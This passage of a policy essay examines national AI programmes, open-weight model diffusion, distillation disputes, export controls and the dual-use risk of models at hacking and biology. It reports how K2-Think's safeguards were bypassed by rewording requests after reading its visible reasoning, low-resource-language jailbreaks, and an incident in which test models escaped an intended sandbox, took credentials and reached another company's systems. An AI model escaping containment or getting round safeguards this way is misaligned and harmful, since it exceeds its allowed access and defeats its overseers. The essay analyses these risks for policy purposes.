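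An adapted model inherits the base model's gaps, and its new owners usually can't inspect the base model's training data. If they train it too heavily on new text, it can lose abilities it had before.

### Foreign base models in national programmes

Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which foreign model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama. They include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second, and projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland build on Mistral models.

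Llama's lead reflects past choices more than current ones. It already had 14 uses in the January 2026 data, so it seems to have gained no new projects in the following six months. Before 2025, Alibaba's Qwen was the base of only one national project, Singapore's SEA-LION. It gained one more in each quarter of 2025, and by mid-2026 projects in five countries used it: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

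The Emirati case shows how little hardware agreements restrict the choice of models. G42 had given up its Huawei equipment to win American trust. In September 2025, a few months after Stargate UAE was announced, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen 2.5. None of the published conditions on G42's American chips covers the origin of the models that run on them.

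National programmes also add to the supply of open weights. Consensus Drift finds that 43 of 50 language-model projects have released their weights or promised to. A government that pays for a model therefore often makes it available to everyone else, including countries that could not have obtained the chips to train it.

Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, involved closer transfer than downloading Qwen, which provides only the weights and whatever documentation Alibaba chose to publish. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support, and the base was reportedly a proprietary Chinese model, according to CNAS. Kazakhstan therefore got access to engineers who had built such models and, if the reports are right, to weights that were not public.

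This kind of help could teach Kazakh engineers things they would not learn from downloading open weights. But it ties the programme to one supplier, because only that supplier can provide a successor to its proprietary base model. How much Kazakhstan gained depends on how much of the work its own engineers did, which is not public.

### Distillation

A developer distilling a model first sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the teacher. It collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest. For a question x and an answer made of word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers

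L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each fragment of the teacher's answer. The student learns most from answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which is why developers of closed models often hide that reasoning or show only a summary.

Distillation is a normal technique when the developer owns the teacher model or has permission to use it. The dispute is about distilling closed models against their owners' terms. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied that September in material published with a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said it had not deliberately trained the base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

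The accusations of 2026 were much larger. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

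Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to Reuters' questions in November. The public cannot check Anthropic's attribution because the account records behind it are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

### How much distillation contributes

The total of 200 million exchanges is large for fine-tuning but small for training a model from scratch. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 200 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the text used for A.X K1, shared among several developers.

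A small amount of good data can make a big difference. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It trained one by reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuned the other on outputs from its own R1 model, as part of a project that used about 800,000 examples. On a set of American competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47 per cent and the second 72.6 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself.

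That result is for mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning. Imitation worked less well in an older study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

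Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so with the smaller releases between flagships. The initial training still needs a great deal of computing power. A follower can thus use distillation to get more out of a base model, but must have a good one first.

There is now some evidence that restricting access to models hinders distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences have cut the volume of reasoning outsiders can extract by 90 to 99 per cent. The defences stop users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, limit or ban suspicious accounts, and charge for some malicious requests even when these return nothing useful. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed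 both companies. One said Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

If those anonymous accounts are right, distillation does add something. They would also support Anthropic's argument that one company's defences will only shift distillation to its competitors unless they adopt the same defences. But the accounts don't show how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without distillation. Measuring that would require training it again from the same base without the disputed data.

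The same defences could affect national programmes that have done nothing wrong. If the best models become closed and their owners block distillation, teams that use openly licensed models to generate training text, as SK Telecom does, will have to use weaker models or produce more of the data themselves.

### Engineers and researchers

People carry knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as why a training run failed or which apparent improvement disappears at a larger scale. SK Telecom's engineers roughly tripled the speed of their chips without buying better ones. South Korea's proposed Frontier AI project budgets 1.25 billion won ($900,000) for each researcher it recruits from abroad, which suggests that the government values such experience highly.

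The United States has long attracted these people, but its lead is shrinking. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers, the share working in the United States fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. According to newer figures from Stanford's AI Index, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent drop in the latest year. If both percentages are right, arrivals a year earlier were at about 55 per cent of their 2017 level. The AI Index figures count only arrivals, so they do not show that researchers already in the country are leaving.

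Foreign training matters less than it used to, at least in China. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. A ban on Chinese students in American laboratories would not have prevented most of them from acquiring their skills. Smaller countries have fewer experienced teams to learn from, so they probably depend more on foreign training.

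Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, shows how a foreign company's laboratory can benefit both its home and host countries. In 2015, four of its researchers published the residual network, a now widely used design that made very deep neural networks trainable. One of them, Kaiming He, moved to the United States, and another, Jian Sun, became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the US government blacklisted in 2019. The laboratory's founding director, Kai-Fu Lee, who earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh, later founded 01.AI, the company that helped Kazakhstan.

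### Rules on intangible transfers

Export control law covers knowledge. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes technical data, such as blueprints and models, and technical assistance, so teaching someone, like sending a file, may need a licence. But these controls cover only technology for listed items, and according to SIPRI they generally exempt basic scientific research.

This leaves little to license in most AI work. Knowing how to train a language model efficiently is not specific to any weapon, and since November 2026 the US control list has had no entry for model weights under which such knowledge could be controlled. Sharing knowledge of how to design or make an advanced chip is much more likely to need a licence. An engineer who advises a foreign ministry on both subjects could therefore need a licence only for the advice on chips.

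Enforcement is also hard. SIPRI notes that some researchers do not realise they are exporters, and that proving an intangible transfer may require audits with digital forensics. Such audits cannot detect knowledge that an engineer has memorised.

Governments can control whom people work for more effectively than what they know. The US rules of October 2022 barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. In response, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The rules worked because chipmaking requires repeated visits by people whose employers have a lot to lose, but Chinese engineers kept what they had already learned from those visitors.

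The Chinese government has stopped a company from taking its technology abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. A registration rule in force since October 2026 requires Chinese owners of listed AI technologies to notify the government before control passes to a foreigner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

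### Strong encryption in the 1990s

People who doubt that governments can control software often cite the American export restrictions on encryption, which the government had largely given up by 2000. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Printed books were exempt, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program in 1997.

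The controls did affect ordinary products. Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys but exported one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Most foreign users kept the weak encryption because it came with their browser. Some websites still accepted export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this.

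The precedent therefore shows only that controls could not keep strong encryption from anyone willing to look for it. For several years, they did keep it out of products that millions of people used without thinking about encryption. The failure to stop determined users matters more when the target is a foreign intelligence agency or a national AI programme.

PGP could also run on any home computer, but a large AI model cannot. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Just holding the weights in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, because the system also needs memory for users' text and has to answer at a reasonable speed. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million.

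### What chip controls still limit

That cost prevents most individuals and small criminal groups from running Kimi K3 privately. The Tehran researchers who adapted Llama 2 on four gaming cards had 96 gigabytes of memory, about a fifteenth of what Kimi K3's weights alone would need. But the cost hardly excludes a state. Sixty-four chips are less than a tenth of the number that triggers the November rental rule, and the smuggling scheme that US prosecutors described in Florida involved enough chips for six such systems.

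Chip controls have a stronger effect on the scale at which a state can use a model. Suppose a 64-chip system produces 10,000 tokens a second and a hacking agent uses 50 of them. The system can then run 200 agents at once, and a state that wanted to run 10,000 would need 3,200 chips. The same limit applies to defenders and to a government that wants a downloaded model to serve a whole country.

Changing such a large model takes more hardware than running it. Ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so retraining all of Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use. Developers can also distil a large open model into a small one that runs on a single server, though it will usually be less capable. Hardware costs therefore do provide protection, but it weakens as small models improve.

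Chip controls also affect which weights Chinese companies can publish next. Moonshot rents much of its training capacity overseas, and a person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all of it could lengthen the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more. The source expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was also late, partly because of the defences against distillation. If releases are delayed, a programme that plans to adapt each new Chinese model would have to wait too, even though the United States does not restrict downloading them.

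### The American dispute over Chinese open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived debate in Washington over restricting Chinese models in the United States. The Commerce Department had drafted rules in summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. The options included sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays an Axios report.

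Supporters of restrictions point to possible backdoors, alleged distillation of American models and hackers' use of open weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Some supporters also have a commercial interest, since cheap Chinese models compete with American ones.

Opponents reply that foreign attackers would still have the weights after a ban, while American companies would lose a cheap tool that also helps defenders. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to scare off regulated companies, and warned that too much risk would push start-ups to less reliable hosts. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the proposals showed anxiety about losing a technological monopoly and would not stop China's progress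 (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

Opponents of restrictions are right about attackers abroad, because a public file is just as easy to copy after American firms stop using it. The argument for restrictions is much stronger for sensitive government systems, where a hidden flaw would do the most damage and officials can choose another supplier.

Policy so far has roughly followed that line. By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models from the commercial market nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes two narrower measures that Congress was considering. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including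 Alibaba and 01.AI, or models substantially derived from theirs.

The clause on derived models could affect national programmes. K2-Think, which is built on Qwen, appears to fall under it, and AlemLLM might too. A government that hopes to share AI tools with the American military would then have a reason to avoid Chinese base models. For companies, The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that both American and Chinese models carry legal risks, and that using several models does not by itself remove them.

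### Whether Beijing will limit future releases

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their export control list. Exporting the weights or other core technology of a large model would require a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

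The proposal would still allow open release. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the commerce ministry says that publishing a model's weights would qualify for an automatic licence (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Serving a model to foreigners over a network would need no licence, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. A future model like AlemLLM could therefore need Beijing's permission if its base model met one of the tests for restriction.

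Even an automatic licence would give Beijing a quick way to hold back a particular model, which it has mostly lacked, because it could stop granting the licence automatically. It has also promised easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it could offer access as a reward, as Washington does with chips.

In mid-November the list was still a draft, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), although the duty to register exports already applied. Companies had already begun to adjust. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba may have had commercial reasons too, since a company cannot charge for every use of a model that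 customers run themselves.

A general halt to Chinese open releases seems unlikely, because openness won these companies their foreign users and the ministry has made a special effort to protect it. Selective limits on the largest models and on cyber abilities are much more likely. These would matter little to a programme that adapts a 70-billion-parameter model for translation or public services, since the size threshold is almost thirty times higher. South Korea would have more to lose, because it hopes to come close to the best Chinese models and wants a model suited to cyber defence.

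## Whether more national developers raise or lower dual-use risk

A new model helps an attacker only if it does some harmful task better, more cheaply or less visibly than the tools the attacker already has. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the risk a model adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk. Showing that a Swiss or Korean model can write a convincing phishing email does not establish marginal risk, because many free models can do that too.

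Let N be a national model's ability at some harmful task and O the ability of the best open-weight model. If attackers can get both, the national model adds

max(0, N − O).

In most countries, national developers currently add almost no dual-use risk through their models' general abilities, because national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, as CNAS found.

However, a model can be mediocre overall and still lead at one task. The result also depends on what other developers publish. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their largest models, as Beijing's draft export list would allow, O would stay at about the level of Kimi K3. National programmes that are now well behind would eventually pass that level, and the next government to publish a model could raise O a lot.

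If ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, together they may give attackers a dangerous tool, even though each can truthfully say that it added little.

### How far open models trail closed ones

According to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

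The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert, and a smaller set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

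The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and later compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses the newer GLM-5.3 using a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, gave a shorter lag for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

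| Open model | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models since January 2026, overall | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST | 4 months |

When the frontier moves quickly, a model that is only months behind can be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

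On these figures, a national model would add general misuse ability only if it trailed the closed frontier by less than roughly four to eight months. South Korea has one of the better-funded programmes, and estimates of its lag range from about one to five years.

### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the company published the weights. The evaluators used two tests.

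One test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

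The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to progress from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory, and finally to running code of its choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall but never managed to run code of its choice, which the best closed models did on about half of the tasks.

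Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which passes 90 per cent after 22 attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. A cheap model that usually fails can therefore still be useful to an attacker, provided that failed attempts do not alert anyone.

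The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards, and they ran only a few tests of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. The results suggest that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended company by itself but struggles to use a flaw in well-maintained software to take control of a machine.

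Kimi K3's weights are now public under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A national model therefore makes hacking easier only if it beats Kimi K3's results.

### Newer results on hacking

Later tests suggest gaps of different sizes. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different assessment. But in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos model in 14 per cent. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of network-attack tasks in tests by the company Vals, and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model 81 per cent.

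Part of the explanation is probably task difficulty, since a test cannot show much difference between two models if both can do most of the tasks or hardly any of them. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued publicly that such models are dangerous.

The most capable closed models have also advanced since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route. Both models took control of it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows defence was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

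OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one could match Astra's result on this test between January and April 2027. The lag may well be longer on such a hard test, but a national model that arrived after an open model had caught up would again add little dual-use risk.

### Biology and specialised models

Biological misuse is harder to measure than hacking, because an attacker also needs laboratory skill and researchers cannot safely test the final step. Models already do well on written questions. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities.

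The best direct evidence on practical work is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks similar to those involved in building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. Pooling the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement from AI, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered the novices, made no difference or helped them substantially.

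With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models probably matched those mid-2025 systems around early 2026. The trial is therefore some evidence of what a novice can get from one, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could use good advice without first learning to handle cells, or about the stronger models released since.

OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. The trained model still did worse than o3, and in biology it did only slightly better than other open models. A national programme could run the same test before publishing its weights, though it would need people skilled enough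 to imitate a serious attacker.

Specialised models are the main exception to the argument that weaker models are harmless. Evo 2, released in 2025, is a model trained on DNA instead of text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) then trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and recovered some of the missing ability to make predictions about them.

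That took far less computing than a frontier model needs. A health ministry with an unusual collection of pathogen data, or a security agency with a store of unpublished software flaws, could build a narrow model that beats every freely downloadable model at one dangerous task. Industry-specific national projects already exist, including a French defence programme and a Ukrainian platform for defence data. There seems to be no public evidence that such a project has produced a uniquely dangerous model, but militaries would be unlikely to publish such evidence.

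### Safeguards on national models

Few national models have been through a published test of their safeguards against dangerous requests. The Emirati model K2-Think is an exception. Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI bypassed its safeguards within hours of its release in September 2025. The model showed users its reasoning, including which rules had led it to refuse, and Polyakov used this information to reword his request until it complied.

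Programmes that adapt foreign models can also damage safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 further on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A team that teaches Llama a new language could cause the same kind of loss, and would not notice without testing for it.

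The safeguards on leading open models are already weak. Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt attacks in the British and American evaluation, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past this by asking again. If a model refuses half the time and each attempt is independent, it will accept about 97 per cent of requests within five tries. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. Users can still remove such controls once they have the weights.

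Poor safeguards on another downloadable model therefore add little risk. They matter more if a government runs the model as a free public service, because an attacker who could not afford the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 could use the government's chips instead. However, the operator of such a service can log requests and close accounts.

National programmes could also fix a weakness in foreign models, whose safeguards can fail in languages with little training data. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Trying each request in several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time. Later models have probably improved, but speakers of a language are best placed to find and close such gaps.

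### Stolen weights and failed containment

Theft of model weights is a minor problem for most national language-model projects today because they have published their weights or promised to, and thieves have little reason to steal what they can download. Theft becomes a serious problem if a programme approaches the frontier and keeps its weights private, or if foreign developers install copies of closed models in national data centres.

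RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. A small country could face the same foreign intelligence services as OpenAI or Google, with a much smaller security team.

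Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a useful defence against theft of model weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's compressed weights takes 13 days instead of a few hours, which gives guards and monitoring software much longer to notice. This works because models' answers to customers are tiny compared with the weights. It does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

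Developers can also cause harm when no one steals or misuses their models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and argue that containment failures account for a substantial share of near-term risk.

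More developers of capable models would mean more of these tests, some run by less experienced teams. Comparing a national model with the best freely downloadable one is a poor way to measure this danger, since the weaker model can still break into a badly protected hospital's systems. But a programme that never trains a model can also have such an accident while testing one it downloaded.

### Military use by the state

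A state that pays for a national model may itself put it to military use. A foreign supplier can sometimes prevent this by refusing certain uses or cutting off service. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. Gupta (2026) uses this case in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* to show how a private foreign supplier can decide the outcome of a military operation.

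Gupta also worries that a supplier could interfere less visibly, by slowing its service, reducing a model's accuracy or replacing it with an older version, and then deny having done so. Armed forces that run their own model on their own chips avoid this risk. India used AI-assisted targeting in its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan but still depends on foreign hardware, and replacing that hardware would give it a good deal of freedom.

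Whether that independence makes the world safer depends on how the government uses it. Ukraine wanted to defend itself, but another government could use the same independence to attack a neighbour or spy on its own citizens. Gupta warns that a system built to deliver welfare can be redirected to internal security, where the rules proposed for military AI do not apply.

Foreign suppliers provide only limited restraint. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI took its place within hours. The American exemption for advanced chips in the UAE extends to the Emirati armed forces. Open weights also make a supplier's conditions hard to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence banned military use.

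National programmes probably raise the risk from military use more than the risk from criminals. Criminals have little reason to use a national model unless it is better than the best model they can download. An army may prefer a weaker model that nobody else can switch off, especially if it can train the model on secret data.

### Computing centres as latent capacity

A computing centre can become more dangerous without any new chips if its operators get better at training models. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, while Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as much. The scores are too close to tell which model is better, and Epoch labels Grok 4's computing figure speculative.

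At the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, 1,000 H200s could do the computing for Kimi K2.5 in

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or just under six months. Several national programmes have that many chips and have not produced a model as good. They presumably lack some of Moonshot's data, methods and experience, and perhaps its access to stronger models' outputs. If they acquired these, their existing computing centres would be enough to train one.

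A government that wanted to attack someone sooner would not need to train a model. If 64 chips can run 200 hacking agents, as in the earlier Kimi K3 illustration, then 1,000 chips could run about 3,000. Within an afternoon, an intelligence agency could switch the national cluster from tutoring schoolchildren to running those agents. The agency could also buy its own chips in secret, so the national cluster adds danger mainly to the extent that it is larger than what the agency could afford alone.

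### The chance that someone releases a dangerous model

Suppose n developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each publishes it with independent probability p. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5 per cent, the total probability is 5 per cent for one developer and 40 per cent for ten. Ten developers would each have to reduce p to about 0.5 per cent to keep the total at 5 per cent.

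Real decisions are not independent. Developers read the same research, run the same tests and watch what the others do. A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability r, all of them make the same choice and otherwise each decides alone. The chance of at least one release is then

rp + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

and r is also the correlation between any two developers' decisions.

| Developers | Independent (r = 0) | Partly correlated (r = 0.5) | Always the same choice (r = 1) |
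|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Correlation lowers the chance of at least one release but makes releases more likely to happen together. It can also change p, because if one company publishes a powerful model and suffers no consequences, others may become more willing to publish theirs.

National programmes add less risk if somebody else is likely to publish an equally dangerous model anyway. If the probability of that is x, independent of the national programmes, ten independent programmes raise the overall chance of a release by (1 − x) × 40 percentage points, or 4 points when x is 90 per cent. If a national programme's model comes out first, it can still do extra harm by giving defenders less time, but only until the other model would have appeared.

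The number n should also include only developers that have a dangerous frontier model. Most of the 184 projects in the CNAS index cannot make one, so using 184 in the formula would greatly exaggerate the risk. But if the dangerous level of ability stays fixed and defences do not improve, more programmes will reach it over time. Developers that already publish open models will probably release one at that level first, unless they stop publishing.

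The same formula applies to theft. If ten sites hold the same secret weights and each has a 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 18 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers with good intentions can also publish something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them mean well, but each judges the action's value with some error. The most optimistic member acts, even if the others think it is a mistake.

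Suppose publishing a model has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

Developers can counter this by giving some weight to each other's restraint. In the example with five developers, each could require an estimated benefit of at least 0.82 before publishing, which brings the chance that at least one publishes back to 16 per cent. They could also share their test results and follow a majority vote, but developers in rival countries would have to trust each other's results. Stricter rules would also delay some good releases.

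The model assumes shared goals, actions that cannot be undone and errors that are at least partly independent. Publishing weights is effectively irreversible, but governments' goals may differ, since a country may gain prestige or users from a release while others bear most of the harm. In that case better information would not be enough to prevent the release. The curse also works in reverse when any member can veto an action, as when a single government withholds a useful defensive model from everyone.

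### When more competitors make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a different danger, that developers neglect safety to finish first. In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

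How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity (e) towards the other teams. At e = 0, it is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

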